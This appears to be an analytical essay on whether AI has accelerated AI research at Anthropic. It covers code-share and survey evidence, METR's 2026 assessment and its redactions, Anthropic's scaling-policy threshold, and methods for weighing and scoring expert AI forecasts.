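Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, but the share could be that high even if Claude didn't speed up the lab. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and now merges another 400 from Claude. The AI share is 80%, but if the 400 lines do nothing useful, the lab is no better off. The share also can't pass 100%, so it will stop rising even if AI's contribution keeps growing. Anthropic's figures are unaudited, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company published them days after filing to go public.

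Output per engineer has no upper limit, so it can show later gains. At Anthropic, code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate a labour uplift of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else.

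That estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time out of coding, so eight times the code implies a very large speed-up per hour of coding, which leaves much more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have moved time into coding, so the speed-up per hour is smaller. Kwa calculates an uplift between about 2.6 and 3.1 in either case.

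The estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1. People also build things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web interface for watching long agent runs and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for one sanity check. His central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

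An increase in code can also lead to a smaller increase in finished products. A software company that writes three times as much code but tests and reviews it no faster may release only slightly more software. In an AI lab, a large increase in code could likewise produce a much smaller increase in model quality.

### Asking the staff

Surveys of staff can capture work that code counts miss, such as planning and analysis, but the results depend on what the survey asks. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median speed-up of three times but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. The gap makes sense if people use AI for extra tasks of little value. Making a chart in five minutes instead of an hour is a twelvefold speed-up, but the chart may not have been worth an hour of work. Participants estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work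 by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. Their median estimate was fourfold in March 2026. By October, informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions gave an average of about 12-fold. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

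The fourfold figure was probably not a true labour uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a true uplift would have to cover meetings as well as coding, and Redwood thought one that large very unlikely. The figure also fits poorly with Anthropic's account. If labour has a weight of 0.55 in research and compute has 0.45, a fourfold labour uplift would make research 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1, times as fast. But a month after the survey, Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short of" an AI-driven doubling.

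Small surveys are an even weaker basis for a safety decision. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

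### Trials that developers won't join

A controlled trial can measure how much AI speeds people up without relying on their own impressions. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The two groups of tasks were otherwise alike, so any consistent difference in time could be attributed to AI. The developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR collected the data from February to June 2025, so the results don't measure how much today's agents help. The developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to discount surveys of self-reported speedup, although people with more practice may judge better.

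METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but this time many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Suppose AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast. If the first half refuse, the trial will measure a gain of only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Some developers now run several agents at once, so it is hard to measure how long each task took.

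For these reasons, Becker and colleagues consider the new data unreliable and think the speed-up is probably larger than the data suggest. METR has also tried to estimate an upper limit on the speed-up without a trial, using 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would only measure how fast people finish tasks someone has already chosen. A lab could finish every task twice as fast and still wait just as long for chips, or spend the time saved on uninformative experiments. We have to look at the models themselves to find out whether faster work leads to better ones sooner.

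### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and why. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor had access to the models themselves.

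Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

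METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. People were still involved, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

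### Telling a new slope from a single jump

To estimate a change of pace, an analyst can fit a line that is allowed to bend at one date:

AECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t<sub>0</sub>)

Here t is time and t<sub>0</sub> is the date of the bend, October 2025. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it, so the acceleration is (b + c) ÷ b. Anthropic once put its older trend at about 13.6 points a year. If that is b, an acceleration of 1.9 means a new slope of about 25.8 points a year.

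A single unusually good model can look like a bend in the trend. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the older trend in the spring of 2026. If the slope had risen to 25.8 in October 2025, models would have been 5.8 points above the trend almost six months later, about when Mythos Preview appeared. A one-off jump of 5.8 points would have given the same score. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, was only about one point above the trend, which seemed to support a one-off jump. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it didn't represent the best Anthropic could do.

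The predictions of the two explanations diverge over time. By October 2026, a one-off jump would still leave the best model 5.8 points above the old trend, and a steeper slope would put it about 12 points above. Most of the models whose scores could distinguish the two explanations were not public. METR could place these models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump, but the newer internal models make that argument hard to defend. Adding the internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

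The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or the assumptions that turn test results into a scale. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. One important assumption is how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, going from 95% to 98% on a test counts as much as going from 50% to 72%. If the last few questions are not as much harder as the curve implies, it overweights the final points, and recent progress looks faster than it is.

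Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's older models may understate their ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first would favour an acceleration below 1.9, and the second would be consistent with 1.9. The data don't settle which is right, so I would treat 1.4 as a realistic possibility, not an extreme case.

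### Crediting the change to AI

AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which were trained with a new method. An analyst has to rule out new methods, more compute and more staff as causes before crediting AI with a change of pace.

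METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so the 80% figure is the hardest of the main findings to check.

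Compute for experiments, unlike training compute, may account for much of the speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because they have more ideas to test. Suppose AI multiplies labour by K and the lab also multiplies experiment compute by K. With weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research speeds up by a factor of K<sup>0.55</sup> × K<sup>0.45</sup>, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute.

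This split assumes that the cost of extra chips doesn't rise as the lab uses more of them. But a lab has to buy them or take them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the lab will add less compute, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling.

METR and Tadepalli could both be right. Without better AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to add the experiment compute, so in that sense AI caused both parts of the gain. But a forecaster estimating the speedup in a lab with a fixed number of chips should use a figure closer to Tadepalli's. METR did not publish separate estimates for each stage of training. These would have offered another check, because if AI is the main cause, the stages where it does most of the work should have sped up most.

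### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

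The redactions matter more for judging the cause of the acceleration than for judging its size. Even without the redacted evidence, readers have the AECI result, with its range of 1.1 to 2.9. The redacted evidence is also not decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Saturation could bias the estimate either way. It can hide recent gains, but it can also give the few remaining points too much influence on the scale. This makes AECI less reliable just when the threshold decision depends on it.

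METR compared the past year with a period in which Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly, which would make the acceleration look too large. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than its pace in that period, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors may pay more for a company whose product is improving faster. But a finding of faster improvement could also bring tighter regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, so it isn't clear which result the company would have preferred.

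One METR team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. However, Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful interpretation less likely.

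Together, these doubts are a better reason to give a wide range than to lower the central estimate by much. Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up, but it is much less certain that the pace has doubled. The evidence is of little use for judging open-ended work.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to its models' abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

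Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

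METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. That week, Anthropic wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

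| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | "Well short of" an AI-driven doubling |
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | Below 2 |
| August | Anthropic, private risk report | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| September | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| November | METR, from AECI | 1.9 |
| November | METR, overall judgement | About 2 |

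Anthropic's August statement compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the pace of progress with an earlier period. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. So even if METR's central estimate is right, the speedup from AI at Anthropic could be below a factor of two on the August measure.

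The July policy is easier to meet, because AI only has to be a plausible main cause and Anthropic only has to expect the doubling. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable under that wording. But the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, and METR's baseline may have been a slow period. The central estimate is also almost exactly at the threshold, so the evidence supports "plausibly crossed" better than "crossed". The rule depends on whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1, and none of these measurements is precise enough to tell.

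### Evidence from OpenAI, Google and public discoveries

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about how much faster its models improve. In mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000, according to Fortune. These figures measure spending, so they would rise even if the agents wasted most of the money.

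The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This measure is closer to research progress than lines of code, but The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's researchers also had more compute, so agents can't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures. Its November update added an OpenAI version of the ECI, which outsiders can compare more easily with METR's analysis of Anthropic.

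Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components with people still involved. METR also found that people were still involved at Anthropic, so the two companies may be automating research in similar ways. They disagree about how much this affects the overall pace. Anthropic may be ahead, or the companies may mean different things by a significant acceleration. Deciding between these explanations would require applying the same measure to both companies.

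Public records of discoveries offer a check that no lab controls. In an August 2026 note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined whether language models had raised the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Algorithms are the most relevant because better ones can directly reduce the cost of training. An increase in software vulnerabilities found would be weaker evidence, since AI could be very good at finding them and still add little to model development.

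Discovery counts can also give a minor result the same weight as a major one, and they rise when more people search. They leave out improvements that labs keep secret, which probably include the most valuable ones for training. A flat count would therefore be weak evidence against an acceleration inside Anthropic. METR has tried to solve part of the attribution problem by using the public record of the NanoGPT speedrun to classify which contributions came from people and which from agents.

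### Data that would let outsiders check

Naam argues that Anthropic should match the detail of OpenAI's data, and it would take only a few series to test METR's main conclusions.

| Data to publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Scores of all models, including unreleased ones, with the date most staff gained access | Whether progress has a new slope or jumped once |
| Training compute for each model | Whether METR was right to rule it out as the cause |
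| Research staff and experiment compute for each quarter | How to divide the credit between AI, hiring and chips |
| Acceleration at each stage of training, with AI's share of the work | Whether the stages with the most AI sped up most |
| Success rates on a fixed set of real research tasks | Whether gains extend beyond benchmarks, and how labs compare |

Labs could publish most of this without giving away their methods. They could index staff and compute to 100 in a starting quarter and report only changes from that level, and they could publish scores for unreleased models after a six-month delay. The delay would make the scores less useful for warning of a sudden acceleration, so an outside evaluator would still need to see them immediately.

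The scores alone would test the central finding within a year. If the old trend was 13.6 points a year and the new pace continues, Anthropic's best internal model in October 2027 should score about 24 points above that trend. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, the gap should still be about six points. A gap much larger than 24 points would mean progress had sped up again.

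## Reading expert surveys and forecasting panels

Lab records describe the recent past, but forecasts also depend on questions nobody has data for yet, such as whether fully automated research would cause an intelligence explosion. For these questions, forecasters often rely on the opinions of informed people, which researchers collect through surveys, interviews, panels of trained forecasters and prediction platforms.

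### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

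Respondents also considered an intelligence explosion, assuming that such machines already existed. The median respondent thought it about as likely as not that a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. But the median chance of explosive progress within two years of the machines' arrival was only 20%. Multiplying that by the 10% chance of such machines by 2027 gives about a 2% chance of an explosion by 2029 that starts this way. Kokotajlo's figure for a software-only singularity by about the same date is over 50%, but the two figures describe different events, because the survey's machines must also do all physical work and AI could automate AI research long before that. Respondents also answered two questions closer to automated research, on when the job of AI researcher would become fully automatable and when AI could research and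 write a high-quality machine-learning paper. The even-odds date for the paper was 2042, 19 years after the survey.

Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, her *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* still listed the results as "coming soon".

A larger survey is less useful for dated forecasts because its question about AGI gave no date. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of more than 4,000 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. The response rate was 4%, according to Grace. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Someone who thinks AGI is very likely could still reject "inevitably", so the 24% may not all be predicting a ceiling.

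Some surveys measure what respondents think should happen instead of what they think will happen. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Respondents could hold that view because they expect an intelligence explosion soon, or because they dislike what AI already does.

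### What interviews add

Interviews can reveal why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were in academia. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about what happens next and when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.

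Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on self-improvement or related subjects, and found ten of their 25 participants through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations, so agreement among 20 of the 25 does not mean that 80% of AI researchers agree. A risk can also be severe but unlikely. Counts also depend on how researchers categorize participants' answers. According to the study's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use, while in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them internal.

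### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has over 300 experts, 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. The panel started in June 2025, and members spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Grace's survey takes about 15 minutes. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, a change in its results is more likely to mean that people changed their minds than that different people answered.

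The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, with a median date of 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

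### Six years of progress in two

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute produced the best-known survey or panel estimate of the speed of self-improvement, but from only eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, that would mean a millionfold increase in two years.

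The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Anyone quoting the 18% should attribute it to the superforecasters.

The superforecasters' median forecasts for the compression were 8% overall and 18% if AI passes the month-long test. Someone who holds both views can put the chance of passing at no more than 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. This limit is only a rough guide to the group, because the two medians may come from different people. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth ranked answers, so one or two people could move it a lot. METR calls the results suggestive and notes that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

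The pilot's experts and superforecasters would have learned little from better scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks last about a day, because many of them already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts would think the compression was more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still doubt it.

To meet the deadline, the two-year period has to start by the beginning of 2027 and end before 2029. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is a doubled pace, which is still short of threefold, though it uses a different measure and a more recent baseline.

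### Platforms, open polls and petitions

On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it until the question closes, so the overall forecast can change at any time. Nobody draws a sample, so there is no response rate. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) nevertheless describes an open Metaculus question, "Conditional date of Artificial General Intelligence", as a survey. A reader should note the day the forecast was read, the number of forecasters and the rules for settling the question. As the question's title indicates, the date is also conditional, so it can't be used as an unconditional forecast.

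Open polls attract people who already care about the subject. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in the 2025 edition of an online forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these forecasters, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040 and fear the consequences. Their median of 2030 is 17 years earlier than the date from Grace and colleagues' survey. Some of the gap must come from leaving out physical work, and some from who chose to participate.

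A petition is even weaker evidence of typical opinion. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement warns of a "real risk" of rapid acceleration but gives no probability, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign.

| Source | Answers given | Who answered | Response rate | Main result |
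|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | 15% | 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2047 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | Over 4,000 AI researchers | 4% | 51% think AGI inevitable; no date |
| Field and colleagues | Aug–Sept 2025 | 25 researchers | 14% of those invited | 20 of 25 see automated AI research as a top risk |
| METR pilot | Published Aug 2025 | 8 experts, 10 superforecasters | Invited group | 20% and 8% for six years of progress in two, before 2029 |
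| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | April–May 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Standing panel | Median expert: 80% chance of AGI before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| AI Futures Project poll | 2025 edition | Online volunteers | Open to anyone | Median of 2030 for AI better at every cognitive task |

### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the date for occupations is 69 years later.

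The researchers don't know why the question about occupations produced a much later date than the question about tasks. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and may have found it harder to imagine machines replacing them all. Some may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, though both questions asked only about feasibility. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a large gap in the 2016 survey too. The 352 researchers in that survey put the 50% date for full automation of labour 122 years away, much later than their date for machines doing every task. Quoting 2047 alone therefore leaves out a later answer to nearly the same question.

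The format of the question also affects the forecast. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of machines doing every task. The other half gave the chance of this happening by fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. The first format put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight. The shift from 2060 to 2047 is still meaningful because both surveys mixed the formats, but at 13 years it is smaller than the 17-year gap between formats.

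Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Estimates that change this much with the way the question is presented provide almost no information about the risk.

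The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of a rapid-progress scenario. The panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match for reality. They could all have been certain that progress would be moderate and still have answered 23%, if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake. The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem because panellists give the chance that more than half the panel will agree.

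How researchers combine the answers can matter as much as the question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates two steps: fitting a curve to each person's few answers, then merging the curves. Suppose three people give a milestone a 5%, 10% and 90% chance. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves, while LEAP's headline figures are medians, so similar dates, such as 2047 from one and 2050 from the other, aren't evidence that the two groups agree.

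### Who answers, and what they share

A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who decline hold different views from those who respond. If 60% of respondents expect an intelligence explosion but only 40% of non-respondents do, then with a 15% response rate the true share is 43%. Grace tried to limit this problem by paying $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Some people still declined because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, refused the 2023 survey because of how its questions were framed, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

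The measurable biases in that survey look small, and one of them makes its dates too late. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. A subtler bias affects every survey of specialists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve.

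Large samples don't cancel mistakes that everyone shares. If each pair of respondents' errors has a correlation of ρ, then n people are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.2, 300 people are worth about five, and so are 2,778. Much of the correlation must come from reading the same benchmark charts and company announcements. Sources can also feed one another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, find a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030, with guidance from over 100 experts. They also draw on Forecasting Research Institute research, so a forecaster who adds their report to LEAP counts some of the same evidence twice.

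Commercial interest is harder to correct for. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect rapid progress, but they also see unreleased models, so the split between company researchers and academics in Field and colleagues' interviews could reflect either financial interest or knowledge. The company view still deserves some weight, since Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found company leaders only slightly too optimistic over 18 months. It is more useful to check whether people make the same forecast when they have something to lose by it. The petition for tools to slow frontier research is some evidence of sincerity, though people risked little by signing it.

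### How quickly the answers expire

In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so nearly all the progress expected for the year had happened while experts could still respond.

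An earlier wave went out of date even faster. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a hard coding test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that 33% meant five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The jump exaggerates the gain in ability, but GPT-5.2 had still reached the score forecast for the end of 2030.

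Forecasts of distant events don't necessarily become outdated as quickly as short-term forecasts. A panellist can be wrong about this year's coding score but right that physical work or unreliable judgement will delay AGI for decades. But if a panellist predicted a late date because AI couldn't do a task it now does, that date needs revising.

### Weighing a survey

1. Write down the exact question, with its conditions, and compare it with the event you want to forecast.
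2. Date the survey by when people answered, then list what has happened since that would have changed their minds.
3. Find out who could have answered and who did. Treat an open poll as the view of its volunteers.
4. Look for a second wording of the same question. If the answers differ, keep both as a range.
5. Check whether the result is a mean or a median, and turn conditional answers into overall probabilities.
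6. Compare groups with different incentives, and don't count sources that rely on the same evidence as separate confirmation.

LEAP's AGI question from spring 2026 makes a good example. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. If that happens, the expert's dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. The chance by a given year is then

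P(by year) = P(before 2100) × P(by year | before 2100)

For 2039, that is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, and for 2050 it is 40%. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore describes an event that is less likely than not, according to these answers.

Estimates for other years require a guess about the shape of the curve. The table uses two shapes. The first is straight lines between the points, starting from zero in 2026. The second is a lognormal curve, which rises slowly at first, fitted to the 2039 and 2050 answers.

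| By the end of | Straight lines | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6% | 2% |
| 2035 | 14% | 11% |
| 2039 | 20% | 20% |
| 2045 | 31% | 32% |
| 2050 | 40% | 40% |

The choice barely changes the figure for 2045 but triples the figure for 2030, so the survey is weak evidence about the next few years. Multiplying two medians is also an approximation, since the panellist with the median probability may not be the one with the median dates. The institute could avoid this by multiplying each panellist's answers and then taking the median of the results.

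The answers are seven months old. If the news since May moved all the dates five years earlier, the straight-line figure for 2035 would rise from 14% to 22%. A forecaster who makes this shift should give reasons for it, such as METR's finding at Anthropic, and show the result with and without it.

Even the adjusted figure is for AGI that most of the panel recognises, at a limited price. An AI company could automate its own research years earlier with a system that is too expensive to sell or poor at most other jobs. The 22% is therefore more useful as a check on the overall timeline than as the probability of recursive self-improvement.

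## Scoring earlier predictions

A panel's forecast deserves more weight if its members have been right about AI before. Checking this requires a scoring rule and enough questions with known outcomes to tell skill from luck.

### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

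Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The log score uses only the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

Under the log score, the same 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.69 either way. Under both rules, your expected score is best only if you give the probability you really believe. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but the log score is infinite if you give 0% to something that happens.

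Suppose two people answered five questions in January 2025 about what would happen by the end of that year. The outcomes are real. The first outcome comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the other four come from Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025.

| Question | Outcome | Bold forecaster | Brier | Log | Cautious forecaster | Brier | Log |
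|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | 95% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score is at least 85% | No | 98% | 0.96 | 3.91 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
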